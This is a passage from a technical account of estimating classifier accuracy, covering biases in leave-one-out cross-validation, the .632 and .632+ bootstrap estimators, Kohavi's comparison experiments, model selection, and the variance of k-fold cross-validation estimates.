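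Average accuracy over Kohavi's 500 holdout splits was 27.68%. No split could exceed 32%, because the species the algorithm predicts, the most common one in training, has at least 34 of the 100 training irises and so at most 16 of the 50 test flowers. Stratified ten-fold cross-validation puts five flowers of each species in every fold, so any prediction is right for 5 of the 15 test flowers, or 33.3%.

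Nobody would use this algorithm, and it would be easy to dismiss the example as a curiosity. But Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed that the same mechanism affects ordinary algorithms. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients are ill. Leaving out an ill patient reduces the share of ill patients in the training set to 49/99, or 49.5%, and leaving out a healthy one raises it to 50/99, or 50.5%. In general, with N examples, labels y of 0 or 1 and an average label μ, the training average after leaving out example i is

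(μN − yᵢ)/(N − 1).

The average of the training labels depends only on the label left out, and it is lower when that label is higher. Many algorithms pull their predictions towards this average, especially when the attributes are uninformative, so they give slightly lower scores to the patients who are ill.

Austin and colleagues measured the effect with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. In leave-one-out, each model has only one test patient, so computing the AUC requires pooling scores from many models, and small shifts in scores between models can distort the ranking. On purely random data, a common form of logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, far worse than guessing, while random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour rule averaged 0.48. A dummy model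 that ignored the patients' attributes and returned the negative of the average outcome in its training data got a perfect AUC of 1.

Exact stratification fixes the problem. When each test set had the same class proportions as the whole dataset, logistic regression on random data averaged 0.50. But exact proportions are often impossible, and the scores then stayed too low. For example, a test set of five can't exactly represent a class that makes up 10% of the data. Austin and colleagues therefore proposed removing one more training example in each round, chosen at random from the opposite class to the test example, which keeps the class proportions in the training set constant.

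How much this matters depends on the problem. Across 49 public datasets, rebalancing raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains were largest on hard problems and almost absent where the model was already close to perfect. In two published medical analyses the changes were small, from 0.692 to 0.697 for predicting premature birth and from 0.817 to 0.833 for predicting side effects of a cancer treatment.

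### The bootstrap and the number 0.632

The bootstrap builds its training sets by drawing with replacement. The researcher draws one example at random from a dataset of n, records it, puts it back, and repeats until there are n draws. Some examples are drawn more than once, and those never drawn can serve as the test set.

How many are left out? The chance that a single draw misses a given example is 1 − 1/n, and the draws are independent, so the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The logarithm of this is n·ln(1 − 1/n) = −1 − 1/(2n) − …, which approaches −1 as n grows. The chance itself therefore approaches e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and the chance that the example appears at least once is

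1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 0.632.

On average, a bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples in the original dataset. This approximation is good even for small datasets, since the exact value is 65.1% for ten examples and 63.4% for a hundred.

One bootstrap sample of the ten tumours might contain those with diameters of 1.0, 1.5, 1.5, 2.9, 3.7, 3.7, 5.3, 6.6, 6.6 and 7.5 cm. This leaves out the benign tumours of 2.3 and 4.2 cm and the malignant one of 5.9 cm. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels the 2.3 and 5.9 cm tumours correctly but labels the 4.2 cm tumour malignant, because its nearest neighbour in the sample is the malignant 3.7 cm tumour. Its accuracy on the left-out tumours is therefore 2/3. The average of this accuracy over many bootstrap samples is called e0, and for the ten tumours it is about 75%.

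Testing only on the left-out examples matters because about 63% of the original dataset is also in each classifier's training set. A classifier that memorised coin-flip labels would score 81.6% on the full dataset (0.632 × 100% + 0.368 × 50%), although its true accuracy is 50%.

Because each classifier has seen only part of the data, e0 is pessimistic in the same way as cross-validation with few folds. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, found that it behaves almost exactly like repeatedly training on a random half of the data and testing on the other half. Resubstitution accuracy is usually too high, so he proposed a weighted average of the two:

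.632 estimate = 0.632 · e0 + 0.368 · (resubstitution accuracy).

For the ten tumours, this gives 0.632 × 75% + 0.368 × 100%, or about 84%.

### Why mix the two?

Efron justified the weights with an argument about distance. A classifier tends to make more errors on examples that are further from anything in its training set. Resubstitution tests it on the training examples themselves, at distance zero. A new example is on average about 1/n from the full dataset, if one measures distance by the share of all possible examples that lie at least as close. A left-out example is further from the bootstrap sample, about 1/(0.632n) on average, because that sample has only 0.632n distinct examples.

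Now suppose that the error rate rises in a straight line with distance, starting at ν and climbing with slope β. Then

- the resubstitution error is ν,
- the true error is ν + β/n,
- the error on left-out examples is ν + β/(0.632n).

Multiplying the last of these by 0.632 and adding 0.368ν gives ν + β/n, which is exactly the true error. The left-out examples are too far away and the training examples are too close, but weighting them by 0.632 and 0.368 gives the right average distance.

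Efron tested the estimate in five simulations with very small datasets. Four used a linear discriminant, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, and one used logistic regression with automatic attribute selection. The table gives the root-mean-square (RMS) error of three estimates in percentage points. RMS error is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the classifier's true accuracy, so it reflects both bias and variance.

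| Simulation | Resubstitution | Leave-one-out | .632 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 examples, 2 attributes | 14.9 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| 20 examples, 2 attributes | 11.6 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| 14 examples, 5 attributes | 20.8 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| 20 examples, 5 attributes | 15.8 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 20 examples, 4 attributes, logistic regression | 13.6 | 16.7 | 9.8 |

The .632 estimate was the most accurate of the three in every simulation. In two of the simulations, leave-one-out did worse than resubstitution because its higher variance added more error than its lower bias removed. Efron still recommended the .632 estimate only with caution. He wrote that its motivation was weak, "leaving open the possibility that the estimator's success here was a fluke".

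*Estimating the Accuracy of Learned Concepts* (Bailey and Elkan, 1993) reported some of the first machine learning tests of the .632 bootstrap. The paper compared this estimate with cross-validation, using synthetic data and FOIL, a program that learns logical rules. The results contradicted the statisticians' preference for .632. According to Kohavi's summary, the .632 estimates had low variance but a large bias, while leave-one-out cross-validation had little bias but high variance.

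### The memoriser

An example that Breiman and colleagues had suggested in 1984 makes the weakness plain. It is the classifier that memorises coin-flip labels, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. Its e0 is about 50%, like its true accuracy, but the .632 estimate also includes the perfect resubstitution score:

0.632 × 50% + 0.368 × 100% = 68.4%,

which is 18.4 points too high. Leave-one-out and e0 alone are both right on average in this case. The distance argument breaks down because the error of a memoriser does not rise in a straight line. It is zero on the training examples and jumps sharply just beside them.

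Kohavi extended the example to any classifier. A programmer can add a memory that recognises the training examples and makes the classifier get them all right or all wrong, without changing how it treats other examples. If new examples never coincide with old ones, true accuracy and e0 stay the same. But for a classifier with an e0 of 80%, the .632 estimate can range from 50.6%, if it gets all its training examples wrong, to 87.4%, if it gets them all right.

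Classifiers that fit their training data perfectly are common, and they include neural networks trained until they make no mistakes on those data. For any such classifier, resubstitution contributes 36.8 percentage points to the .632 estimate of accuracy, regardless of how well the classifier does on new examples. Efron's 1983 simulations contained no such classifier. Martin and Hirschberg (1996) found, as expected, that the .632 estimate was unbiased for linear discriminants but biased for nearest-neighbour classifiers. They preferred cross-validation with ten or more folds.

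### The .632+ repair

Efron and Tibshirani, whose interest in the problem had been revived by Kohavi's study, kept the mixture but let its weights depend on how badly the classifier overfits. To judge that, one needs to know what complete failure to learn would look like. Their reference point is the no-information error rate γ, the error the classifier would have if attributes and labels were unrelated. The researcher estimates it by pairing every example's prediction with every example's label, including those of other examples, and counting the mismatches. With two classes, if a share p of the labels are 1 and a share q of the predictions are 1, this comes to

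γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The relative overfitting rate R compares the observed drop in accuracy with the largest drop one would expect. Writing s for the resubstitution accuracy,

R = (s − e0)/(s − (1 − γ)).

R is 0 if the classifier does as well on left-out examples as on its training examples, and 1 if it does no better on them than it would with unrelated labels. The weight on e0 is then

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R),

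and the .632+ estimate is w · e0 + (1 − w) · s. With R = 0 the weight is 0.632 and nothing has changed. With R = 1 it is 0.632/0.632 = 1, and resubstitution drops out altogether.

For the memoriser, p and q are both one half, so γ = 0.5. R is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, w is 1, and the estimate is the correct 50%. The ten tumours are an intermediate case, with e0 about 0.75 and γ again 0.5, so R is about 0.49 and w about 0.77. The .632+ estimate is 81%, between the 75% of e0 and the 84% of the older formula.

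Replacing the straight line in the distance argument with a curve that levels off at γ gives the .632+ formula. Efron and Tibshirani called this derivation not much more than "a reasonable plausibility argument", so the estimator has to be justified by how well it performs.

### Twenty-four simulations

They tested it in 24 experiments. Most used artificial data from normal distributions, often with just 14 or 20 training examples, and five used real data on vehicles, breast cancer and soybean diseases. The algorithms included linear discriminants, nearest-neighbour rules and decision trees. In seven experiments, the labels were unrelated to the attributes. Each estimate used 50 bootstrap samples, which was enough because the choice of bootstrap samples typically changed e0 by about 2 points, while the choice of dataset changed it by about 10.

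In the median experiment, the RMS error of .632+ was 78% of that of leave-one-out. Most of this gain comes from what Efron and Tibshirani call smoothing. Leave-one-out marks each example as right or wrong, and a small change in the data can reverse the result. The bootstrap tests the same example with many training sets and records how often the answer is right. Leave-one-out counts the 2.9 cm tumour as correctly classified because its closest neighbour is benign. The classifier gets it right in only 77% of the bootstrap samples that omit it, because that neighbour is sometimes missing too. The median standard deviation of e0 was 79% of that of leave-one-out, which Efron and Tibshirani equate to having 60% more training examples.

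The table shows how well the repair works for the one-nearest-neighbour rule. Each cell gives the average accuracy estimate in per cent, with the RMS error in percentage points in brackets.

| Estimate | 14 examples, 5 attributes | The same, random labels | 20 examples, 2 attributes | The same, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.7 | 50.0 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 71.3 (15.1) | 50.4 (16.8) | 58.1 (12.3) | 48.7 (13.6) |
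| Five-fold, repeated ten times | 70.3 (13.3) | 50.4 (13.8) | 58.0 (11.0) | 49.1 (11.7) |
| e0 | 69.7 (12.2) | 50.9 (13.2) | 57.6 (9.5) | 49.3 (9.7) |
| .632 | 80.8 (12.9) | 69.0 (20.7) | 73.2 (16.2) | 68.0 (19.0) |
| .632+ | 74.3 (12.0) | 58.7 (12.8) | 62.0 (9.9) | 56.1 (9.2) |

With random labels, the .632 estimate averages 69.0% and 68.0%, close to the calculated 68.4%. The .632+ estimate removes more than half of the excess over 50% but still averages 58.7% and 56.1%. The calculated value of exactly 50% assumes that e0 is exactly 50%, but e0 varies widely in small samples. When e0 is above 50%, R is below 1 and the estimate again includes some of the perfect resubstitution score. When e0 is below the no-information level, Efron and Tibshirani raise it to that level to keep R from exceeding 1. This removes the low errors but not the high ones, so the average stays above 50%.

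This truncation also makes the comparison with leave-one-out somewhat uneven. It reduces the RMS error, especially in the seven experiments with random labels. Efron and Tibshirani pointed out that truncating the cross-validation estimate would make it more accurate too, though it would add some bias.

Five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times is a stronger alternative to .632+ than leave-one-out, with a lower RMS error in all four nearest-neighbour experiments. It needs 50 training runs, as many as the bootstrap used, and it also averages over many training sets. The .632+ estimator had an advantage of 7% to 10% over it in three of the experiments and 21% in the fourth, where the labels were random and truncation helped most. The e0 estimate, which uses no mixing, came within half a point of .632+ in all four and had almost no bias. For nearest-neighbour classifiers on datasets this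 small, averaging over many training sets mattered more than the choice of weights.

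## Kohavi's experiment comparing the two methods

By 1995 researchers had compared cross-validation with the bootstrap several times, mostly on artificial or very small datasets, and they disagreed about which was better. Kohavi ran two learning algorithms more than half a million times to find out which method works better on the kind of real data that machine learning researchers use.

### Two algorithms and seven datasets

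The first algorithm, C4.5, builds a decision tree, which classifies an example through a series of questions about its attributes. At each step, it looks for the question that best separates the classes. For the ten tumours of the previous section, the first question might be whether the diameter exceeds 4.2 cm. The four tumours above that size are all malignant, so that branch needs no more questions. Of the other six, five are benign and one is malignant, and the algorithm can add another question or stop there. After growing the tree, C4.5 prunes branches that seem to fit only peculiarities of the training set.

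The second algorithm, Naive Bayes, gives each class c a score and predicts the class with the highest one:

score(c) = P(c) · P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c) · … · P(x_m | c).

Here P(c) is the share of training examples in class c, and P(x₁ | c) is the probability of the example's first attribute value within that class. Kohavi's version estimated the attribute probabilities from the observed proportions, or from a normal curve if the attribute was a number. The method is called naive because it multiplies the probabilities as if the attributes were independent within each class.

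Kohavi hoped that conclusions drawn from two algorithms as different as decision trees and Naive Bayes would also hold for others. Changing a few training examples can change the first question in a tree and everything below it, but it barely changes the proportions and averages in Naive Bayes. Neither algorithm starts from random weights as a neural network does, so the experiment leaves out that source of variation.

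Kohavi examined the learning curves of about 25 datasets, each with more than 500 examples, from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. He picked six from different fields: breast cancer, chess, thyroid disease, mushrooms, soybean diseases and vehicles. He needed datasets on which both algorithms were still improving, or at least changing, at 100 examples, because a flat learning curve would have left no bias to measure. He added a seventh dataset with 20 yes-or-no attributes and random labels, on which no algorithm can be right more than half the time.

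Nobody knows the true accuracy of an algorithm on real data, so Kohavi estimated it by averaging the results of 500 holdout splits. For each split, he drew a random sample of a chosen size from a dataset, trained the algorithm on that sample, and tested it on the remaining data.

He then drew 50 samples of the same size from each dataset and computed the estimates from each sample alone, as a researcher with no other data would have to. He varied the number of folds from two up to leave-one-out, tried cross-validation with and without stratification, and varied the number of bootstrap samples. Both algorithms always received the same folds and bootstrap samples. Leave-one-out helps explain the large number of runs. With samples of 100 examples, it takes 100 runs per sample, so 50 samples and two algorithms require 10,000 runs for one dataset and one setting.

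### Bias: small at ten folds, erratic for the bootstrap

Cross-validation underestimated accuracy, especially with two and five folds and on datasets with steep learning curves. With ten folds most estimates were reasonably good, and with twenty they were almost unbiased.

Stratification made the estimates less pessimistic. On the soybean data, stratified two-fold estimates for C4.5 were 7 points higher than unstratified ones, and stratified five-fold estimates were more than 4 points higher. On the vehicle data, the gains were 2.8 and 1.9 points. Soybean has many disease categories, so an unstratified split can leave very few examples of a rare one in the training set.

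On the vehicle data, the accuracy of Naive Bayes fell by more than 4 points as it received more training examples, contradicting the assumption in this account of bias that more data improves accuracy. Kohavi saw something similar on a space shuttle dataset. Theorists had predicted such cases, but he was surprised to find them in real data. When accuracy falls with more training data, cross-validation is optimistic because it trains on only part of the sample.

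With both algorithms, the .632 bootstrap was almost unbiased on the chess, thyroid and mushroom data but highly biased on the vehicle data and the random labels. It was also highly biased on the soybean data with C4.5. For C4.5 on the vehicle data, the estimate was 9.8 points too high.

The error is so large because the formula gives resubstitution accuracy a weight of 0.368, and C4.5's tree fitted its training examples far better than new ones, a milder form of the memoriser's problem. If e0, the accuracy on left-out examples, was no higher than the true accuracy, C4.5's resubstitution accuracy must have exceeded the true accuracy by at least 9.8/0.368, or about 27 points. Drawing more bootstrap samples cannot fix this, because it only brings the estimate closer to the same wrong average.

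### Variance: high at both ends for decision trees

For the bias results, Kohavi averaged 50 estimates, which makes the mean about seven times as precise as one estimate (√50 ≈ 7.1). A researcher with one dataset gets only one estimate, so for the variance results Kohavi reported the spread of single estimates across samples.

Two-fold cross-validation had high variance with both algorithms. Kohavi argued that half of a small sample is often too little to produce a stable classifier, particularly when there are many categories, so the choice of training set adds variation. With C4.5, leave-one-out and leave-two-out also had high variance on three of the seven datasets. Using ten to twenty folds gave less variable estimates, and stratification lowered the variance slightly. The bootstrap had low variance throughout, but its estimates were consistently wrong on some datasets.

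Fifty samples are enough to show large differences in variance, but not small ones. If the estimates are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 5 points is compatible with a true value between about 4.2 and 6.2. The evidence for stratification's slight advantage therefore comes more from its recurrence across datasets than from any single comparison.

The samples also overlapped, since Kohavi drew all 50 from the same finite dataset. Two random samples of 100 from a dataset of 800 share 12 or 13 examples on average, which makes their estimates more alike than estimates from independent samples. For a simple average, sampling an eighth of a dataset in this way lowers the standard deviation by about 6%, and sampling a third lowers it by about 18%. So the true variances were probably somewhat higher than the ones he measured. The overlap affects every method, so it is unlikely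 to have changed their order much.

### Why Kohavi recommended ten stratified folds

Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing a model, even when the computer could handle more folds. He wanted both low bias and low variance when estimating the final classifier's accuracy, but when choosing between classifiers he would accept some bias in return for lower variance, as long as the bias affected all candidates similarly. Ten-fold cross-validation roughly meets this condition because it usually underestimates every candidate's accuracy slightly.

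The bootstrap's bias depends on how closely an algorithm fits its training data, which can differ a lot between the algorithms being compared. On the soybean data, Kohavi reported a high bias for the decision-tree algorithm C4.5 but not for Naive Bayes. The .632 estimate would therefore be a poor way to choose between the two, because it would give C4.5 an undeserved advantage.

Kohavi's case against leave-one-out is less clear-cut. Its estimates had high variance with only one of the two algorithms, on fewer than half of the datasets. He also cited Zhang (1992) and Shao (1993), who proved for linear models that the probability of choosing the best model by leave-one-out does not approach 100%, however much data there is.

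Suppose, for example, that a researcher must decide whether to add a useless attribute to a correct linear model. With a large sample, leave-one-out accepts the attribute if it improves the fit by more than about twice the noise variance. The improvement is random and exceeds that threshold about 16% of the time (the chance that the square of a standard normal variable is greater than 2). More data do not lower this figure. Shao's remedy was to train on a small share of the data and test on almost all of it, whereas ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90%. The theory therefore explains a weakness of leave-one-out but gives little support to ten-fold cross-validation.

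### From good estimates to good choices

Kohavi measured the bias and variance of the estimates for each algorithm separately. He didn't count how often each method would have picked the better of the two algorithms, which is what matters when recommending a method for choosing models. Low variance should help, but the choice also depends on how the errors of the two estimates are related.

Let σ_A and σ_B be the standard deviations of the estimates for algorithms A and B, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The variance of the estimated difference is

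σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

If an unusually easy sample raises both estimates, ρ is positive and much of the error cancels in their difference. Breiman and colleagues noted in 1984 that the difference between two cross-validation estimates tends to be "much more accurate than the two estimates themselves".

Suppose that A is truly 2 points better than B and that the errors follow a normal curve. The table gives the chance that A gets the higher estimate under four sets of invented but plausible values.

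| Standard deviation of each estimate | Correlation of errors | Difference in bias | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0 | none | 64% |
| 4 points | 0.8 | none | 79% |
| 3 points | 0.8 | none | 85% |
| 3 points | 0.8 | 5 points in favour of B | 6% |

In this example, the correlation matters more than lowering the standard deviation from 4 points to 3, and unequal bias leads to the wrong choice of algorithm. The example supports Kohavi's reasoning about the bootstrap, since an error of 9.8 points for one algorithm can easily reverse a ranking. It gives weaker support for choosing ten folds over twenty or leave-one-out, because that choice depends on a correlation he did not publish.

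Breiman and Spector (1992) tested model selection directly in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, which used artificial datasets of 60 and 160 examples to study how to decide which attributes to include in a regression. By Kohavi's account, leave-one-out estimated prediction error with low bias and low RMS error, while two-fold and five-fold cross-validation did worse on models with many attributes. Yet ten-fold cross-validation was better than leave-one-out at choosing a model. This result supports Kohavi's advice, but it also shows that the gap in his argument is real, because a method that estimates error well is evidently not always the best at choosing a model.

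Weiss and Indurkhya (1994) instead studied how far to prune a decision tree. On real datasets with at least 200 examples, stratified ten-fold cross-validation chose trees that were, on average, neither too large nor too small.

### Choosing among trees, rules and neural networks

Cullen Schaffer's *Selecting a Classification Method by Cross-Validation* (1993) is the closest to the test a neural network researcher would want. Schaffer used ten-fold cross-validation to choose among C4.5, C4.5rules (which turns a tree into if-then rules) and backpropagation. Choosing separately for each dataset gave a higher average accuracy than using any one method throughout, and it lowered the risk of a very poor result.

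A selection procedure can have a higher average accuracy than every algorithm it selects from. Suppose algorithm A has an accuracy of 90% on one problem and 70% on another, while B has 80% and 85%. Always using A gives an average of 80%, and always using B gives 82.5%. A procedure that picks the better algorithm 80% of the time gets 88% on the first problem and 82% on the second, or 85% on average. It does better because always using one algorithm means always using the worse one on one of the two problems, while the procedure picks the worse one only 20% of the time. If B were better on both problems, however, always using B would be best, and any procedure that sometimes picked A would have a lower average.

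Schaffer similarly argued that cross-validation suits some collections of problems better than others, so whether to use it depends on what one knows about the problems at hand. A researcher who knows that one algorithm suits the field may do better without it. In *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates I*, Martin and Hirschberg (1996) also took his results to mean that cross-validation is a fairly safe choice for people who lack such knowledge.

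Schaffer's experiment fills part of the gap that Kohavi left, because Schaffer included a neural network and judged the choice of learning algorithm by its results. The experiment shows that ten-fold cross-validation is useful for choosing a learning algorithm, but not that ten is the best number of folds.

### The same estimators on thousands of simulated samples

Martin and Hirschberg could calculate true error rates exactly because they defined the populations their samples came from. In their first experiment, each example had one numerical attribute and belonged to one of two classes, and the classifier was a single threshold. They simulated 4,000 samples of between 10 and 100 examples, with classes that ranged from almost perfectly separable to inseparable.

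The table gives selected results, restated in terms of accuracy, so a negative bias is pessimistic. RMS error here compares each estimate with the true accuracy of the classifier trained on the whole sample, whereas Kohavi's target was the average accuracy over many training sets.

| Estimate | Training runs | Bias, points | RMS error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, one-third for testing | 1 | −0.64 | 12.85 |
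| Resubstitution | 1 | +1.58 | 7.94 |
| Two-fold | 2 | −1.10 | 9.46 |
| Ten-fold | 10 | −0.31 | 7.96 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 to 100 | −0.21 | 8.05 |
| Two-fold, repeated 100 times | 200 | −1.24 | 6.81 |
| Ten-fold, repeated 100 times | 1,000 | −0.27 | 7.59 |
| e0 | 200 | −0.84 | 6.55 |
| .632 | 200 | +0.05 | 6.32 |

Ten-fold cross-validation did about as well as leave-one-out and much better than holdout. The .632 bootstrap was the best estimate here, with almost no bias and an RMS error about a fifth lower than ten-fold cross-validation's. However, the classifier had only one threshold and could hardly overfit, which explains both this result and why resubstitution did as well as ten-fold cross-validation. On decision trees the .632 estimate was biased, as it had been in Kohavi's experiment.

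Repeating two-fold cross-validation 100 times gives most of the bootstrap's advantage, because it also averages over many training sets, but two-fold cross-validation's bias remains. Repeating ten-fold cross-validation helps less, because its training sets share most of their examples and so produce more similar classifiers.

The decision-tree experiments also show why the direction of the bootstrap's bias is hard to predict. The estimate was pessimistic when the true error rate was below about 10% and optimistic when it was higher. For this reason, Martin and Hirschberg warned against using it to compare a pruned tree with an unpruned one, or a one-nearest-neighbour rule with a three-nearest-neighbour rule. In these common comparisons, the candidates differ in how much they overfit.

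Two earlier studies obtained similar results but drew opposite conclusions. Crawford tested the CART decision-tree algorithm in 1989 and recommended the .632 bootstrap because of its low variance. Bailey and Elkan recommended against it because its bias was pessimistic at low error rates and optimistic at error rates above 30%. Either view can be right for estimating the accuracy of one classifier, depending on the size of the bias. Bailey and Elkan's argument is stronger for ranking algorithms, because averaging more runs does not correct a bias that favours one candidate.

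### When a better estimate goes with a worse classifier

Martin and Hirschberg found a problem that affects every method. They simulated a task with 24 possible patients, each described by four attributes, in which a classifier decides whether to prescribe hard contact lenses, soft ones or none. About 1% of the labels were wrong. They drew 200 samples of 24 patients and 200 samples of 96, trained a decision tree on each sample, and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones.

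| Correlation between | 24 patients | 96 patients |
|---|---|---|
| ten-fold estimate and true error | −0.19 | 0.05 |
| .632 estimate and true error | −0.28 | 0.03 |
| ten-fold estimate and .632 estimate | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The two estimates agreed well with each other but had almost no positive correlation with the true error. With 24 patients, the samples with lower estimated errors tended to produce slightly worse trees. Martin and Hirschberg called the correlations with the true error insignificant, but with 200 samples a correlation beyond about ±0.14 would normally count as significant, so the negative correlations are probably real.

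Duplicates are a likely explanation. A random sample of 24 patients contains only about 15 of the 24 possible kinds, and the rest are repeats. When a sample has many repeats, a test patient often has an exact copy in the training set, which makes the tree look accurate. But such a sample also covers fewer kinds of patient, so the tree does worse on the others. The effect should be smaller in most real datasets, which have far more possible examples.

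The lack of a positive correlation is the more general problem. Martin and Hirschberg saw this with several algorithms, although some of the simple threshold problems did show a clear one. Without it, an estimate 2 points above the average for an algorithm may be little evidence that this particular classifier is above average. Martin and Hirschberg concluded that small differences between estimates, such as those between successive steps of pruning a tree, may have little or nothing to do with true differences in accuracy.

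The estimates can still help in choosing between algorithms. When Martin and Hirschberg averaged them over repeated samples, the averages rose and fell with the true error rates across problems of varying difficulty. Cross-validation can therefore detect that one algorithm is much worse than another, but a lead of about one percentage point on one small dataset is weaker evidence of a real difference.

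### Why Efron and Tibshirani preferred the bootstrap

Efron and Tibshirani (1997) later compared the same two methods and favoured the .632+ bootstrap. They disagree with Kohavi less than it seems, because they tested a different bootstrap estimator and used a different standard of success.

Kohavi's evidence against the bootstrap applies only to the original .632 formula. That formula did worst in cases of heavy overfitting, which .632+ was designed to handle, so his experiment cannot show how .632+ would have done on the vehicle data.

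Efron and Tibshirani also judged an estimate mainly by its RMS error, which allows low variance to compensate for some bias. With samples as small as most of theirs, variance is by far the larger problem. An estimate with a bias of 3 points and a standard deviation of 9 has an RMS error of √(3² + 9²) ≈ 9.5 points, compared with 12 for an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 12. Accepting some bias to reduce variance is sensible for someone who has 20 patients and wants one accuracy figure.

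It is less attractive for a researcher comparing algorithms, because those 3 points may apply to only one of them. For instance, .632+ remained optimistic for the nearest-neighbour rule on random labels, but this optimism would not have helped an algorithm that fitted its training data less closely. Repeated cross-validation avoids most of this problem. Kohavi suggested that repeated runs might be a better remedy than stratification when small training sets make an algorithm unstable.

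## How uncertain a cross-validation estimate is

A researcher who gets 90% accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation needs to know how far the true accuracy might be from that figure. With a single holdout test set, the researcher can calculate this uncertainty using the binomial formula. Kohavi worked out when the formula also applies to cross-validation, and later theorists showed what it leaves out.

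### When the binomial formula applies

Kohavi calls an algorithm stable on a dataset if certain changes to the dataset do not affect the predictions of the resulting classifier. In k-fold cross-validation the change is the deletion of one fold. His proposition is that if the algorithm is stable under each of these deletions, the estimate is unbiased and has a variance of approximately

a(1 − a)/n,

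where a is the true accuracy and n the number of examples in the whole dataset. The proof is short. If all k classifiers make the same predictions, cross-validation in effect tests one classifier on all n examples. The number of correct predictions then follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability a, and dividing it by n gives the variance above.

Since k does not appear in the formula, Kohavi concluded that the number of folds does not affect the variance as long as the algorithm is stable. The formula also shows that cross-validation reduces the standard error by testing on every example. For a classifier with 90% accuracy on the 699 tumours of *Proben1*, the standard error would be 1.1 points, compared with 2.3 points if only a quarter of the tumours were used for testing.

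The weak point is the assumption that the algorithm is stable, meaning that deleting examples barely changes its predictions. Kohavi expected deleting one example to change little and deleting a tenth of the data to change more, and he thought a complex algorithm was unlikely to be stable under large deletions. But deleting even one example can change the predictions too much, as it did when leave-one-out gave an accuracy estimate of 0% on the iris data.

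Only an algorithm that ignores its data can satisfy the premise for every dataset the source could supply. The classifier trained without the first fold cannot depend on that fold. It makes the same predictions as the classifier trained without the second fold, so it cannot depend on the second fold either, and the same argument applies to the remaining folds. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) uses an algorithm that ignores its data as a baseline, and its error variance is exactly a(1 − a)/n. Useful algorithms are at best nearly stable, so it matters how much a small departure from stability adds to this variance.

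### Why the spread of the fold scores is misleading

Researchers commonly compute the error bar on a cross-validation estimate in one of two ways. They divide the standard deviation of the k fold scores by √k, or they divide the standard deviation of the n individual right-or-wrong scores by √n. The second method is Kohavi's formula with n − 1 in place of n. Both methods treat the scores as independent.

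The scores from different folds aren't independent, because the training sets overlap. With 100 examples and ten folds, each training set has 90 examples, and any two training sets have 80 in common. If the shared examples happen to be misleading, all ten classifiers do worse, and the spread between their scores doesn't measure this shared error. The examples tested in one fold also help to train the other nine classifiers, which links the scores further.

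Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that only three quantities are needed to describe these links. If the order of the examples doesn't matter to the algorithm, every score has the same variance σ², every pair of scores within a fold has the same covariance ω, and every pair from different folds has the same covariance γ. With m examples in each fold, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is

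σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n)·ω + ((n − m)/n)·γ.

The within-fold covariance ω arises because the same classifier produced both scores. The between-fold covariance γ arises because the training sets share examples and each example is used for both training and testing.

For 100 examples in ten folds, the formula is 0.01σ² + 0.09ω + 0.90γ. The covariances ω and γ have much larger weights than σ² because there are so many pairs of examples. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, σ² is 0.09. If ω and γ are both 0.001, a correlation of about 1%, the variance of the estimate is 0.00189, compared with 0.0009 if both were zero. The standard error rises from 3.0 points to 4.3.

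The expected value of the error bar based on fold scores follows from the same formula. Its square averages

σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n)·ω − (m/n)·γ,

which is below the true variance by exactly γ. In the example it gives a standard error of about 3.0 points, so it misses nearly all of the increase.

Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three contributions in simulations of ten-fold cross-validation, using linear regression with 30 attributes. γ contributed a great deal in small samples, but σ² dominated in large ones because the algorithm returned nearly the same model from every training set. When they increased the standard deviation of the inputs and noise tenfold for 5% of the examples, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 training examples per weight. A large dataset therefore does not guarantee that the ordinary error bar is right.

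### Why one run cannot supply the missing term

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no method that estimates ω and γ from the scores and puts them into the formula can be unbiased for every data source.

They first showed that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of two scores. There are three kinds of product: a score times itself, times another score from the same fold, or times a score from a different fold. If μ is the mean score, their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ². To match the variance formula, the total weights on the three kinds must be

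1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n.

The unknown μ² must also cancel, which requires the three weights to add up to zero. But they add up to (1 + m − 1 + n − m)/n = 1, so no choice of weights works.

The equations have no solution because one cross-validation run gives only one average score. If an unusual dataset raises all the scores by two points, the result looks the same as a run on a typical dataset where the algorithm is two points better. Splitting the same examples into new folds does not help, because the dataset is still the same unusual one. The equations also have no solution for leave-one-out, even though it has no within-fold pairs.

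The theorem rules out only an estimator that uses the scores from a single run and is unbiased for every data source. If a researcher has several independent training and test sets, γ is known to be zero and an unbiased estimator exists. A biased estimator might also be good enough in practice, but γ can lie anywhere from slightly below zero to σ², so without further assumptions there is no guarantee that the bias is small.

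### The accuracy of which classifier?

A margin of error also requires specifying what cross-validation is estimating. In a 2003 working version of the paper, Bengio and Grandvalet considered two possibilities, the error of the one model trained on the whole dataset and the algorithm's average error over many datasets. They chose the average because each fold tests a different classifier and none of these is the final one.

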